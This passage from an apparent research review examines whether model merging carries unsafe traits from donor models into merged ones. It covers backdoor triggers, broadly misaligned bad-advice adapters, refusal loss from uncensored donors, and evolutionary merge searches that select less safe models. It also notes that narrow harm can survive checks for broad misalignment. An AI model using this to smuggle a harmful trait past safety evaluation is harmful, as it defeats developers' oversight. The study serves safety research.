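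*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. One of the paper's BERT models gave the attacker's chosen answer to every review that contained the trigger. After it was averaged with one clean model, the trigger worked 59% of the time. In an average of six models, one clean and five with different backdoors, it worked 13% of the time, close to the 9% rate at which the clean model alone made the same mistake. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% because all six models had that skill.

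How well the backdoor survived depended heavily on the choice of clean model. After equal averaging with a clean model trained on a different collection of film reviews, the same backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time, compared with 78% for a model trained on Amazon reviews. Merging also weakened the backdoor less when the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. Equal coefficients therefore do not guarantee that a trait loses half its strength.

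### Broad misalignment with two kinds of partner

Zhou and Rodolà's 2026 study applies this question to the unsafe traits of modern chatbots. Their harmful donors are the broadly misaligned bad-advice adapters, one medical and one financial for each of two bases, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each merge was a weighted average of a harmful adapter and a partner:

merged change = (1 − q) · harmful adapter + q · partner

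Here q is the partner's share. In the main dilution experiments, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the benign partner so that its changes were as large as the harmful adapter's in each part of the network. Without this step, a 25% share of an adapter with very large changes could outweigh a 75% share of one with small changes.

The partner was either the harmful adapter from the other field, which also causes broad misalignment, or a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task. The table gives the retention of broad misalignment. For a harmful partner, retention is the merged model's rate as a percentage of the weighted average of the two donors' rates. For a benign partner, it is the merged model's rate as a percentage of the harmful donor's rate.

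| Partner's share | Qwen, harmful partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, harmful partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

With a harmful partner, between 83% and 96% of the trait survived at every proportion, with no clear trend. This would be expected if the two task vectors share a part that causes broad misalignment, since averaging leaves that part at full strength. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides independent evidence for such a part, finding that the weights behind different types of harmful output overlap substantially. But Zhou and Rodolà tested only one pairing of topics on each base, and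 Nadaf's combination of four harmful adapters was less misaligned than three of the four were separately. A shared part may preserve a trait less well as the number of donors grows.

With a benign partner, the trait faded much faster than the harmful adapter's share did. When the harmful adapter made up 60% of the mixture, only 10% of the broad misalignment remained on Qwen and 5% on Llama, whereas 60% would have remained if the trait were proportional to the coefficient. A search might therefore produce a badly misaligned model if it gives the harmful adapter a coefficient of 0.9, but at 0.5 it would remove almost all of the trait, even without measuring it.

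### Broad harm fades before narrow harm

Diluting the adapter reduced its narrow and broad harm at different rates, even though dilution multiplies the whole task vector by a single number. In the Qwen medical adapter, a 10% share of the benign partner left 78% of the broad harm and 86% of the narrow harm. A 40% share left 10% of the broad harm and 37% of the narrow harm.

Zhou and Rodolà compared the retention of narrow and broad harm in 28 settings, using four harmful adapters at seven proportions each. Narrow harm had significantly higher retention in 22 settings, and broad harm in none. Most of the other six were at a 10% partner share, where little had faded yet, or at high shares, where both kinds of harm had nearly gone. At partner shares of 10% to 30%, the range in which the narrow behaviour kept at least half its strength on average, the difference was significant in 11 of 16 settings.

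The gap between broad and narrow harm varied between adapters. When Zhou and Rodolà used random numbers as the partner, the Qwen medical adapter at a 25% share retained 38% of its broad harm and 67% of its narrow harm, while the Qwen financial adapter retained 87% and 88%. The financial adapters needed more dilution before either harm faded much. Their narrow results depend on questions that Zhou and Rodolà wrote themselves.

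They then repeated the comparison on Llama with a mathematics adapter and a document-retrieval adapter as partners. Across these and the original runs, the difference was significant in 44 of 56 settings and never reversed. The result also held under six combinations of the alignment and coherence thresholds used to classify answers as misaligned. Between 19 and 22 settings in the original experiment were significant under each combination, and none reversed. Scores from a second model judge and a human annotator mostly matched the original scores, so the ordering is probably real for these adapters.

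One possible explanation is that the field questions help elicit harmful answers. Unlike a user who is bored at home, a user who is bored in a hospital mentions something that resembles the medical training data, so a weakened adapter may be enough to produce a harmful answer.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they diluted training data instead of weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they instructed it to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

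A developer who merges a suspect adapter into a benign model and checks only for broad misalignment may therefore get a clean result while the narrow harm remains. On Qwen at a 40% partner share, the medical merge would look almost safe on general questions but would still have more than a third of the donor's harmful tendency on medical ones. To detect the harm, the developer would have to test the merge on questions from the donor's field, which requires knowing the field.

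### Merge rules and the size of a task vector

The choice of merging rule changes how quickly both harms fade. With a 10% benign partner on Qwen, plain averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment and DARE kept 86%, while TIES kept 48% and DARE followed by TIES kept 55%. The ordering was broadly the same on Llama and at other proportions. TIES also reduced the narrow behaviour, keeping 66% of it in the same Qwen merge, so it does not remove only the unsafe trait. It might also weaken a useful skill from the same adapter.

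These comparisons use about 480 answers per setting, against roughly 1,400 in the main dilution experiments, and the estimates are noisy. At a 25% partner share, plain averaging kept 36% of the broad harm on Qwen here and 51% in the main experiment. The gap between TIES and plain averaging at a 10% share is much larger than this 15-point difference, but smaller differences between rules may be noise.

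Trimming small changes, the first step of TIES, probably does not explain most of the loss. Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's changes, without merging it with another model, and this preserved 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm. Keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Large changes evidently account for most of both behaviours, so a merging rule that favours large changes will not remove the trait by discarding small ones.

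Narrow harm also survived random deletion better than broad harm in all 30 comparisons, which used different random subsets and different proportions of the changes. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the adapter encodes the narrow behaviour more redundantly, so losing or weakening some of the changes damages it less.

The size of the whole task vector also matters. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety-related fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. One rated the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale with 77% accuracy. The other refused 88% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests disguised to get around a model's refusals.

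The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer. It therefore contributed about 95% of the squared length of their equal average. Models merged under four different rules still refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreak prompts, but their accuracy at rating harm was at most 13%.

To test whether the size of the refusal model's changes was responsible, Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which made the changes smaller. With DARE followed by TIES, the accuracy of harm ratings rose from 1% to 20%, and refusals fell from 85% to 29%. The other three merging rules still gave at most 10.5% accuracy, so size is only part of the explanation. The retrained model also refused less often before merging, at 77%. This experiment covers one pair of abilities in one small model, and the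 dominant ability, refusal, was protective. An unsafe trait in a donor with an unusually long task vector could have the same advantage.

Zhou and Rodolà found that an adapter's size can also favour safety. In a separate control, they merged adapters at their natural sizes, as a developer normally would. With the mathematics adapter, narrow harm again outlasted broad harm at all five proportions tested. With the retrieval adapter, a share of only 10% removed both. It had not done so when rescaled, so its natural size presumably mattered. Some benign donors can therefore overwhelm a harmful one, and a search that includes such a donor might produce a safe model by accident.

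All these merges involved low-rank adapters. Zhou and Rodolà did not test merges that average every weight in a model, including those an adapter leaves unchanged, so it is unclear whether broad harm would also fade first in such merges.

### An ability that blending did not reproduce

A merged model could inherit an unsafe trait from a single donor, but two harmless donors might also combine to produce a harmful model. Zhou and Rodolà studied a related case with activation oracles, which are adapters that answer questions about another model's internal signals. One donor was trained to classify those signals, and another was trained to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. A third adapter was trained on both tasks.

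They tested whether each adapter could reveal a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on. The jointly trained adapter succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither of the other two exceeded 9.5%. Merges of those two succeeded 6.2% to 12.6% of the time, depending on the merging rule and proportions.

The reason appears to be geometric, since a merge with one coefficient per donor can produce only weighted sums of the donors' task vectors. On one base model, the best such sum accounted for 37% of the squared length of the jointly trained vector. Separate coefficients for each part of the network raised this to only 40%. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the remainder, the ability to find secret words rose almost linearly with the amount added.

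If some unsafe traits arise only from joint training, merging separately trained donors may also fail to create them, though the experiment tested only one ability, and a harmless one. But Akiba and colleagues' winning merge scored far higher than every donor in Japanese mathematics, so merging can sometimes produce a combined ability well beyond that of any donor. We don't yet know whether two harmless donors could produce an unsafe trait in this way.

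### Lost refusals in 120 merges

Dilution affects loss of refusals differently from emergent misalignment. Ma and colleagues built 120 merges from three assistants, of which Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were strongly aligned and Mistral-7B was weakly aligned. They merged each assistant with either a mathematics donor or an "uncensored" donor, which had been edited to remove refusals. They used four merging rules and five merge coefficients, and sent every merged model the same 400 harmful requests.

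The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four rules. The donor's influence increases from left to right with its coefficient, λ.

| Base and donor | No merge | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
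| Llama, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored donor made the merged model steadily less safe, while the mathematics donor appeared to make it safer. Ma and colleagues attribute most of that apparent improvement to the mathematics merges giving fewer responses that their two classifiers wrongly labelled harmful. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and the classifiers often labelled responses to these requests harmful. The benchmark's official test for word-for-word copying flagged none of a sample of these responses from the original and mathematics-merged models.

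The four rules gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other on the two stronger bases, even though TIES was much harsher in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment. A likely reason is that each of these merges has only one donor, so TIES has no opposing changes to resolve and only trims.

The two traits are easier to compare by retention, which is a merge's increase over the base as a share of the increase at λ = 1, where the merge is essentially the donor itself. At λ = 0.6, the Qwen merge kept about 67% of the uncensored donor's effect and the Llama merge about 36%. When a harmful adapter made up 60% of Zhou and Rodolà's mixtures, only 10% of its broad misalignment remained on Qwen and 5% on Llama. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that dilution reduces the loss of refusals considerably less than it reduces broad misalignment.

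Other donors gave different results. Ma and colleagues merged two more uncensored models into Qwen at λ = 0.6. The first donor complied with 63% of harmful requests and its merge with 47%, so the merge kept about 63% of the donor's excess over the base. The second donor complied with 68% and its merge with 62%, so that merge kept about 88%. A developer therefore cannot predict from the coefficient alone how much of the trait a merge will inherit.

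The Mistral results come closest to the case of a donor with both a skill and an unsafe trait. The mathematics donor was trained on ordinary mathematics, but at λ = 1 it complied with 65% of harmful requests, about as many as the uncensored donor. It had evidently lost some of its refusals by accident, as Qi and colleagues' chatbots did after benign fine-tuning. Most of this loss was already present at λ = 0.4, and the merge stayed near the base model's compliance rate only at λ = 0.2. A search that selects for mathematical skill would therefore need to use a very low coefficient to avoid the harm.

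Ma and colleagues conclude that how much a benign skill reduces safety depends on how strongly the base model was aligned. Mistral complied with almost half the requests before any merge, so its remaining refusals may have been easy to damage. But the pattern is not fully consistent. Adding a mathematics donor to the larger Qwen2.5-14B at λ = 0.6 raised the compliance rate from 8% to 14%, more than sampling error would usually produce. The rate barely changed on Phi-4-mini (12% to 14%) and stayed at 2% on Gemma-2-9B. All these rates are for plainly worded requests, and a low rate did not predict how well a merge would withstand adversarial prompts.

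### Blending an assistant back towards its base

Ma and colleagues started their merges from a finished assistant, with whatever safety it already had. If a merge starts from a raw pretrained model instead, any reduction in the assistant's share may remove some of its safety. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* by blending assistants with their own base models. They wanted to make the assistants less overconfident, and they also tested the blends for loss of safety.

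Mixing a small share of the base model into the assistant had a surprisingly large effect on safety. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the Gemma-3-12B assistant scored 86.4%. The score fell to 58.2% with 10% base and to 43.3% in an equal blend, almost the same as the base's 43.2%. The Qwen2.5-7B assistant fell from 82.8% to 58.1% with 10% base, slightly below the base's 60.3%.

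Useful abilities did not fall in parallel. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the same 10% of base weights lowered Gemma's score only from 77.1% to 76.2%, but lowered Qwen's from 71.4% to 56.8%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, improved. Gemma scored highest with 40% assistant and 60% base weights, reaching 44.3% compared with 39.8% for the assistant alone. At that proportion, its ToxiGen score was no better than the base model's.

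A developer who chose the Gemma blend by MMLU-Pro accuracy alone would therefore pick one that had lost all the toxicity protection added by the assistant's training. This can happen even when no donor was trained on bad advice or had its refusals edited. Increasing the base model's share adds useful knowledge but also reduces safety.

These numbers warrant caution. ToxiGen does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and its scores for Gemma were identical for the base model and for blends with 10%, 20% and 30% assistant. This looks more like a floor effect than a gradual measure of harm. Scores on WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help with dangerous activities, changed by only a few points across the whole range.

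Hu and colleagues argue that blending adds no new risk to the public because anyone can already download the base model, and no blend is less safe than the base. However, their Qwen blends scored slightly lower than the base on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. Comparing blends with the base also does not help a user who replaces a safe assistant with a more accurate blend and assumes the blend is just as safe.

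### Traits that all donors share, and traits that only one has

A trait that every donor shares is like a fixed gene variant, one that every member of the population carries. Selection cannot reduce it because there is no alternative to favour. If the merge coefficients must sum to one, changing the proportions of the harmful medical and financial adapters would likewise leave their common component at full strength, however precisely the search measured fitness.

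If a merge search's coefficients can sum to less than one, it can move the whole blend towards the base, an option that genetics lacks. This weakens the unsafe component, but it also weakens the donors' useful changes. Without that option, someone has to add a donor that lacks the unsafe trait, much as migrants bring a lost variant back into a population. The benign adapters in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments were such donors.

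A trait found in only one donor can spread by hitchhiking only if it survives dilution. In an equal average of three donors, each has a coefficient of one third. Evidence from two-adapter mixtures suggests that broad misalignment from one donor would probably vanish at that level if the other donors were benign and had task vectors of similar size. Selection for the misaligned donor's skill can prevent this by raising that donor's coefficient, and a large task vector can have a similar effect.

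Merges also dilute traits less when their coefficients sum to more than one. Akiba and colleagues' winning merge had three coefficients of about two thirds each, twice those of an equal average. At a coefficient of two thirds, an uncensored donor in Ma and colleagues' grid would keep roughly three quarters of its effect on Qwen and a little under half on Llama. At the same coefficient, a harmful medical adapter in Zhou and Rodolà's mixtures would keep between 10% and 37% of its broad misalignment on Qwen, and between 5% and 19% on Llama.

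## What searches on task scores have done to safety

Researchers chose the proportions in the merges above. When a search chooses them instead, the resulting blend may keep much more or much less of an unsafe trait. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, came closest to testing this directly. They merged safe and unsafe donors, used an evolutionary search to choose the recipe based on subject questions alone, and then counted how often the selected merge answered dangerous requests. Their donors were models of that period with seven or eight billion weights. Researchers have since used searches to merge newer and larger models, but none seem to have repeated the safety measurement.

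### The donors and the search

In each merge, a general assistant supplied most of the safety and one or two specialists supplied subject knowledge. The first merge combined Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics specialist, and the second combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. A third added WizardMath to the Mistral pair.

Hammoud and colleagues used the assistant as the base and gave each specialist a single merge coefficient, so a specialist's skill and its lost refusals could not be adjusted separately.

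The specialist models generated the questions used to measure fitness. Hammoud and colleagues showed each specialist three sample questions from public tests, prompted it to generate another, and then had it answer its own question. They collected 1,000 question-answer pairs this way and removed duplicates, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A merged model's fitness depended on the probability it gave, word by word, to the specialist's answers, so fitness measured resemblance to the specialist's text rather than accuracy.

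CMA-ES then ran for 100 steps, tuning the merge coefficients and the other settings of TIES, DARE followed by TIES, or SLERP. For comparison, Hammoud and colleagues ran a grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values, and kept the merge with the best accuracy on the subject tests. For a pair of donors merged with TIES, the grid had three densities and three coefficients.

The safety test gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of responses labelled safe (the alignment score) and the accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered science for the Mistral pair, biology and medicine for the Llama pair, and scientific reasoning (the ARC test) for the three donors.

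| Donors (alignment) | Rule | Grid search: alignment | Grid search: accuracy | Evolutionary search: alignment | Evolutionary search: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (91.5), MAmmoTH (64.8) | TIES | 72.7 | 53.7 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 53.3 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama (97.9), OpenBioLLM (48.3) | TIES | 89.3 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
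| | SLERP | 82.3 | 74.1 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| Mistral (91.6), WizardMath (80.0), MAmmoTH (65.0) | TIES | 76.5 | 59.2 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

The evolutionary search produced the less safe merge in seven of the eight comparisons, by 3 to 27 points. Sampling error in a score based on 1,733 prompts is only about one point, so the choice of prompts cannot explain most of these gaps. Random variation between searches might explain some of them, since two runs of CMA-ES can end with different recipes. Hammoud and colleagues give one figure per search and do not report the spread across repeated runs.

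They conclude that existing merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. The Llama pair fits that conclusion. OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers far more often than Llama did, and the TIES merge from the evolutionary search retained 36% of the difference, compared with 17% for the grid-search merge. A merge that only inherited a diluted trait would retain less than 100%. But the Mistral pair's merge from the evolutionary search retained 112%, and the three-donor merge retained 160% of MAmmoTH's excess over Mistral.

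### Accuracy and safety fell together

Hitchhiking can happen only if the unsafe donor improves the score that the search optimizes. In the Mistral pair, there was little to gain. The searched TIES merge scored 52.0 on science questions, above Mistral's 49.6 but below the 53.1 that MAmmoTH scored on its own. The three-donor merge also scored below its best donor, with 56.2 on ARC against MAmmoTH's 57.2.

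The Llama pair is better evidence for hitchhiking. Its merge scored 73.2 on biology and medicine, above both donors' scores of 68.9 and 71.8. But the grid search found a merge that scored 74.1 and gave about half as many unsafe answers.

In the published figures, the more accurate merges tended to be the safer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the lost refusals had travelled with the skill. Besides the merges in the table, Hammoud and colleagues made one for each set of donors with LM-Cocktail, a formula that weights donors by their loss on the same generated questions. The correlation between accuracy and alignment is 0.96 across the seven Mistral merges made without safety data, 0.66 across the seven Llama merges, and 0.96 across the five three-donor merges. Price's covariance formula implies that selecting among these merges for accuracy would have raised the average alignment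 score.

The sample is small, all the merges in it had already passed some selection, and they came from different merging rules. The search also ranked its candidates by their loss on the specialists' answers, which may relate to safety quite differently than accuracy does. Still, the pattern looks more like a mix of good and bad merges than a trade-off between skill and safety.

### Less safe than every donor

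The three-donor TIES merge scored 49.1 on alignment, almost 16 points below its least safe donor. No weighted average of the donors' scores could be that low, so the merging itself probably damaged the refusals. The searched TIES merge of the Mistral pair also scored below both its donors, but only by 3.2 points, about twice the sampling error of the difference.

Such damage does not require an evolutionary search. Hammoud and colleagues tested a public DARE merge of seven Mistral-type models that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times. The merge scored 53.0 on alignment, below all seven donors, whose scores ranged from 61.8 to 93.0 with a mean of 77.5. Ma and colleagues' unselected merges of Mistral with a mathematics donor also lost safety, so Mistral's refusals may simply be easy to break.

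The arithmetic suggests one way for a merge to end up less safe than all its donors. Let a be the change that assistant training made to the raw Mistral model, and let w and m be the changes that produced WizardMath and MAmmoTH. With the assistant as the base, plain task arithmetic gives

merged = raw + a + λ₁(w − a) + λ₂(m − a) = raw + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·a + λ₁·w + λ₂·m

If both coefficients are 0.7, the assistant's training enters with a coefficient of −0.4. Unless the specialists received the same training, the merge then subtracts the assistant's safety training from a raw model that never had it, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted toxicity from GPT-2. This can happen even if no donor passes on an unsafe trait.

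It is unclear whether this happened. TIES and DARE modify the sum, and TIES averages the parameter changes it keeps, which could prevent the total from growing so large. Hammoud and colleagues do not publish the winning coefficients, which would also be the most direct check on hitchhiking. If the hypothesis is right, the search raised the unsafe donor's share.

The lengths of the task vectors could also matter. In Choudhary and colleagues' equal merges, made without search, the longer vector won 73.5% of the sign conflicts between individual weights. If MAmmoTH's vector was much longer than WizardMath's, it could have dominated the three-donor TIES merge even if selection did not favor it.

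### How the questions affected the result

Selecting for subject knowledge did not always reduce safety. With SLERP, the evolutionary search on the Llama pair produced a merge that was 3.7 points safer and 0.1 points more accurate than the grid-search merge. The TIES search, which lost almost 10 points of safety, used the same donors and generated questions.

Changing the questions had an even larger effect. Hammoud and colleagues repeated the TIES search on the Llama pair with 1,000 real questions from the subject tests' validation sets, separate from the final test questions. Alignment rose from 79.8 to 89.7, slightly above the grid-search merge, and accuracy rose from 73.2 to 73.8. The search still selected only for biology and medicine, and OpenBioLLM was as unsafe as before. Most of the original alignment loss therefore seems to have come from the generated questions or from chance,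 not from selecting for the skill itself.

One possible reason is that the generated questions rewarded imitating the specialist. A model usually gives high probability to text it has written, so a search that scores candidates on the specialist's own answers may favour the specialist's weights directly. Wording, length and layout affect such a score even when they don't improve accuracy. The lost refusals would then be hitchhiking on the specialist's style, and a search that counts only correct final answers might not produce this effect.

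The experiment with real questions makes this explanation less certain, because Hammoud and colleagues again used model-written answers. Perhaps questions that a specialist invents are closer to its training data and reward imitation more strongly. To test this, someone could keep the questions fixed and compare a search scored on the specialist's text with one scored on correct answers.

The search may also have overfitted, finding a recipe that suited its own questions and little else. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar failure outside merging, in the software that gives an AI agent its instructions and tools. After a search evolved this software to do well on one set of tasks, its combined score for working and secure results on new tasks fell from 43.3 to 35.0. The combined score does not show how much of the loss was in security, but the drop shows that a narrow search can leave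 a system worse than before, as the search on generated questions may have done.

### An English ability that nobody selected for

Abrantes and colleagues found a harmless parallel when they used M2N2 to merge four image generators. One donor, JSDXL, was trained on Japanese prompts, and the other three mainly on English ones. The search used no English captions. Each candidate generated images from Japanese captions, and its fitness was the similarity of those images to the photographs the captions described.

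The winning model could nevertheless process English prompts. Abrantes and colleagues used it to generate pictures from 100 Japanese captions and their English translations, then compared the two pictures for each caption using a network that converts images into lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.787, where 1 would mean identical lists. JSDXL scored 0.701, and the three mainly English donors scored between 0.567 and 0.584.

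A search can therefore leave an ability in place even when its fitness score does not measure that ability, and the same could be true of an unsafe trait. However, the English ability probably did not hitchhike from a single donor, because three of the four donors were good at English. Any blend that gave those three a reasonable share might have kept the ability, with or without selection.

A model also needs to understand both languages to score high on this measure, so better Japanese could raise its score without any change in English. Abrantes and colleagues merged only the part of the model that draws the image. They kept JSDXL's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, so the search could not have removed whatever English the encoder already handled.

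### Later searches

More recent studies of evolutionary merging have used stronger models without testing how they respond to dangerous requests. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) merged models with 4 to 35 billion weights and selected for reasoning. Their main model, with 27 billion weights, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%. The nine benchmarks they report for it all test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness.

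Their recipes would make an interesting safety test because they allow some recombination. Each has 14 numbers, including separate proportions for the attention layers and the feed-forward (MLP) layers. The recipe found for the 27-billion-weight model took 88% of the feed-forward changes from the specialised parent but only 15% of the attention changes. A second formula then averaged these proportions with estimates of how important each part was to reasoning, so the final blend was less lopsided. The searches at 4 and 31 billion weights found similar proportions. If a specialised parent had an unsafe trait, the merge might keep or lose most of it, depending on which layers were responsible.

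Kim and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could measure refusals in the parents and the merges without repeating the search. They also used some merges as parents for new ones, which would let researchers follow a trait over more than one generation.

Other studies use what they call safety tests as the target of the search. *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moved ten specialised models through the space of possible weights towards the best weights found so far. It ran separate searches for nine tasks, including mathematics, truthfulness and avoiding toxic text. The main results give each winner's score only on its own task, so they leave out the toxicity score of the model optimised for mathematics, which would have been informative here.

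Jiang and colleagues selected for truthfulness and for declining to answer when the model doesn't know. A model can do well on both and still help with a dangerous request. No evolutionary merging study published since 2024 appears to have measured refusals, harmful advice or emergent misalignment as a trait that wasn't part of the fitness score.

### The missing control

An experiment has to compare selected merges with unselected ones to show that selection spreads an unsafe trait. Hammoud and colleagues' grid search cannot serve as the unselected group, because they chose its winners by accuracy. Their study therefore compares two ways of selecting for skill, one of which also used a poor set of questions.

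Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) come closest to an unselected comparison in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights as donors for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. One merging method averaged all five donors. Another, called greedy soup, considered the donors one at a time and added each only if it improved the merge's score on held-out questions. Kozodoi and colleagues report that those scores measured accuracy.

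The comparison covered eight training lengths for each of three model sizes, 24 in all. Models merged by simple averaging refused 10.9% of HarmBench's harmful requests on average, and greedy soups, which select donors for accuracy, refused 11.0%. Selecting for accuracy therefore made practically no difference to refusals. Changing the merging rule made a large difference, since TIES merges of the same donors refused 35.8%.

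Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that greedy soup may leave out the safety donor when that donor lowers accuracy. This would resemble background selection, in which a useful variant disappears because of what it is linked to. If so, the soups should have refused less often than the plain averages, but overall they did not. Plain averaging may have diluted the safety donor so much that leaving it out made little difference.

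This is only weak evidence against hitchhiking. Greedy soup picks donors in a single pass, so it selects far less intensively than 100 steps of CMA-ES. None of the donors was deliberately made unsafe, so the experiment tested whether a protective trait survived, not whether a harmful one spread.

A proper control would draw recipes at random from the same distribution as the search's first generation, and merge the same donors with the same rule. If these random merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH had an average alignment score of 62, blending alone would account for the searched merge's 61.6. If they averaged 75, selection would be a much more likely cause of the lower score.

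Some searches already build the merges needed for a control. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) started each search with random blends of two donors, then evolved the population on one or more of 12 datasets, none of which tested safety. Measuring an unsafe trait in both the first blends and the winners would provide the control. It would also show whether the fitter of the first blends were less safe, which is the covariance that Price's formula requires.

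An experiment would need several searches, because the safety of each winner depends partly on luck. If the alignment scores of both winners and random merges had a standard deviation of 6 points, it would take about 23 searches and 23 random merges to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. Hammoud and colleagues' searches each took about 45 minutes on four A100 graphics cards. At that rate, 23 searches would take about 17 hours, or 3 GPU-days, compared with 50 GPU-days for their whole study.

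## Selecting for safety and separating the trait from the skill

An unsafe trait can hitchhike through a merge search only if the fitness score does not measure the trait, the trait stays attached to the skill, and an unsafe donor is in the pool. Developers have tried to remove each of these conditions, and the results are also evidence of how strongly each one held.

### Adding refusals to the fitness score

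After their searches on subject questions had produced unsafe merges, Hammoud and colleagues ran the searches again with refusals in the fitness score. They had an uncensored model write about 1,000 dangerous questions and put each one to every donor. Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals among the answers, and they kept one per question at random. If no donor refused a question, they dropped it. The search then looked for the merge with the lowest value of

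L = L_safety + α · L_expert

Here L_safety is the merged model's error in predicting, word by word, the refusals, and L_expert is its error in predicting the specialists' answers. A smaller α gives the skill less weight. The main experiments used α = 0.3.

| Donors | Rule | Alignment: skill only | Alignment: with refusals | Accuracy: skill only | Accuracy: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
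| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 61.6 | 78.1 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| | SLERP | 71.9 | 77.6 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 79.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| | SLERP | 86.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | TIES | 49.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| | DARE-TIES | 48.3 | 81.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

For the two pairs, DARE followed by TIES gave nearly the same results as TIES. Alignment rose in all eight comparisons, and accuracy on these subject tests never fell. If the skill and the lost refusals had been inseparable, the extra refusals should have lowered accuracy. Safer merges with at least the same skill evidently existed, even with a single coefficient per specialist, but the original searches missed them.

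The real subject questions give a fairer comparison, because the specialists' invented questions had caused much of the original loss. With real questions, the Llama pair's TIES merge scored 89.7 on alignment without the safety term and 96.2 with it, and accuracy was 73.8 both times. The safety term still helped after Hammoud and colleagues replaced the invented questions, but by 6.5 points instead of 16.

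The safety term may work partly by imitation. Most of the refusals probably came from the safest donor, the general assistant, so a search that rewards predicting them also rewards resembling the assistant. Hammoud and colleagues varied α on the Llama pair and found little change up to 0.5. At α = 1, which puts more weight on the skill, alignment fell to 88.9 and accuracy stayed at 73.4.

Accuracy remained competitive even at α = 0, where the score gives no weight to the skill. This is odd, since such a search might be expected to return something close to the assistant, which scored only 68.9. Perhaps many different blends reproduce the refusals equally well. Hammoud and colleagues also say they report the merges with the best subject accuracy, so the skill could still have influenced the selection.

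Longer searches did not clearly help. Alignment was 95.7 after 50 steps, 96.0 after 100, 97.3 after 200 and 96.3 after 300, while accuracy was 73.2, 73.6, 72.2 and 72.8. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that more steps favour alignment at the expense of accuracy. But the differences are small, and another of their experiments suggests that chance could produce differences of this size. In that experiment, alignment was 95.6 with 200 examples of each kind, 93.0 with 500 and 96.0 with 1,000.

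Even with the safety term, the Mistral pair's best merge reached only 78.3, 13 points below Mistral itself. The method also needs at least one donor that refuses dangerous requests, because otherwise there are no refusals to learn from.

### Keeping a frontier instead of one winner

A weighted sum behaves very differently depending on whether the trait is separable. In the earlier toy case, one coefficient λ gave a task score of 50 + 10λ and an unsafe rate of 10 + 30λ. If the search subtracts w times the unsafe rate from the task score, fitness becomes

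(50 − 10w) + (10 − 30w)·λ

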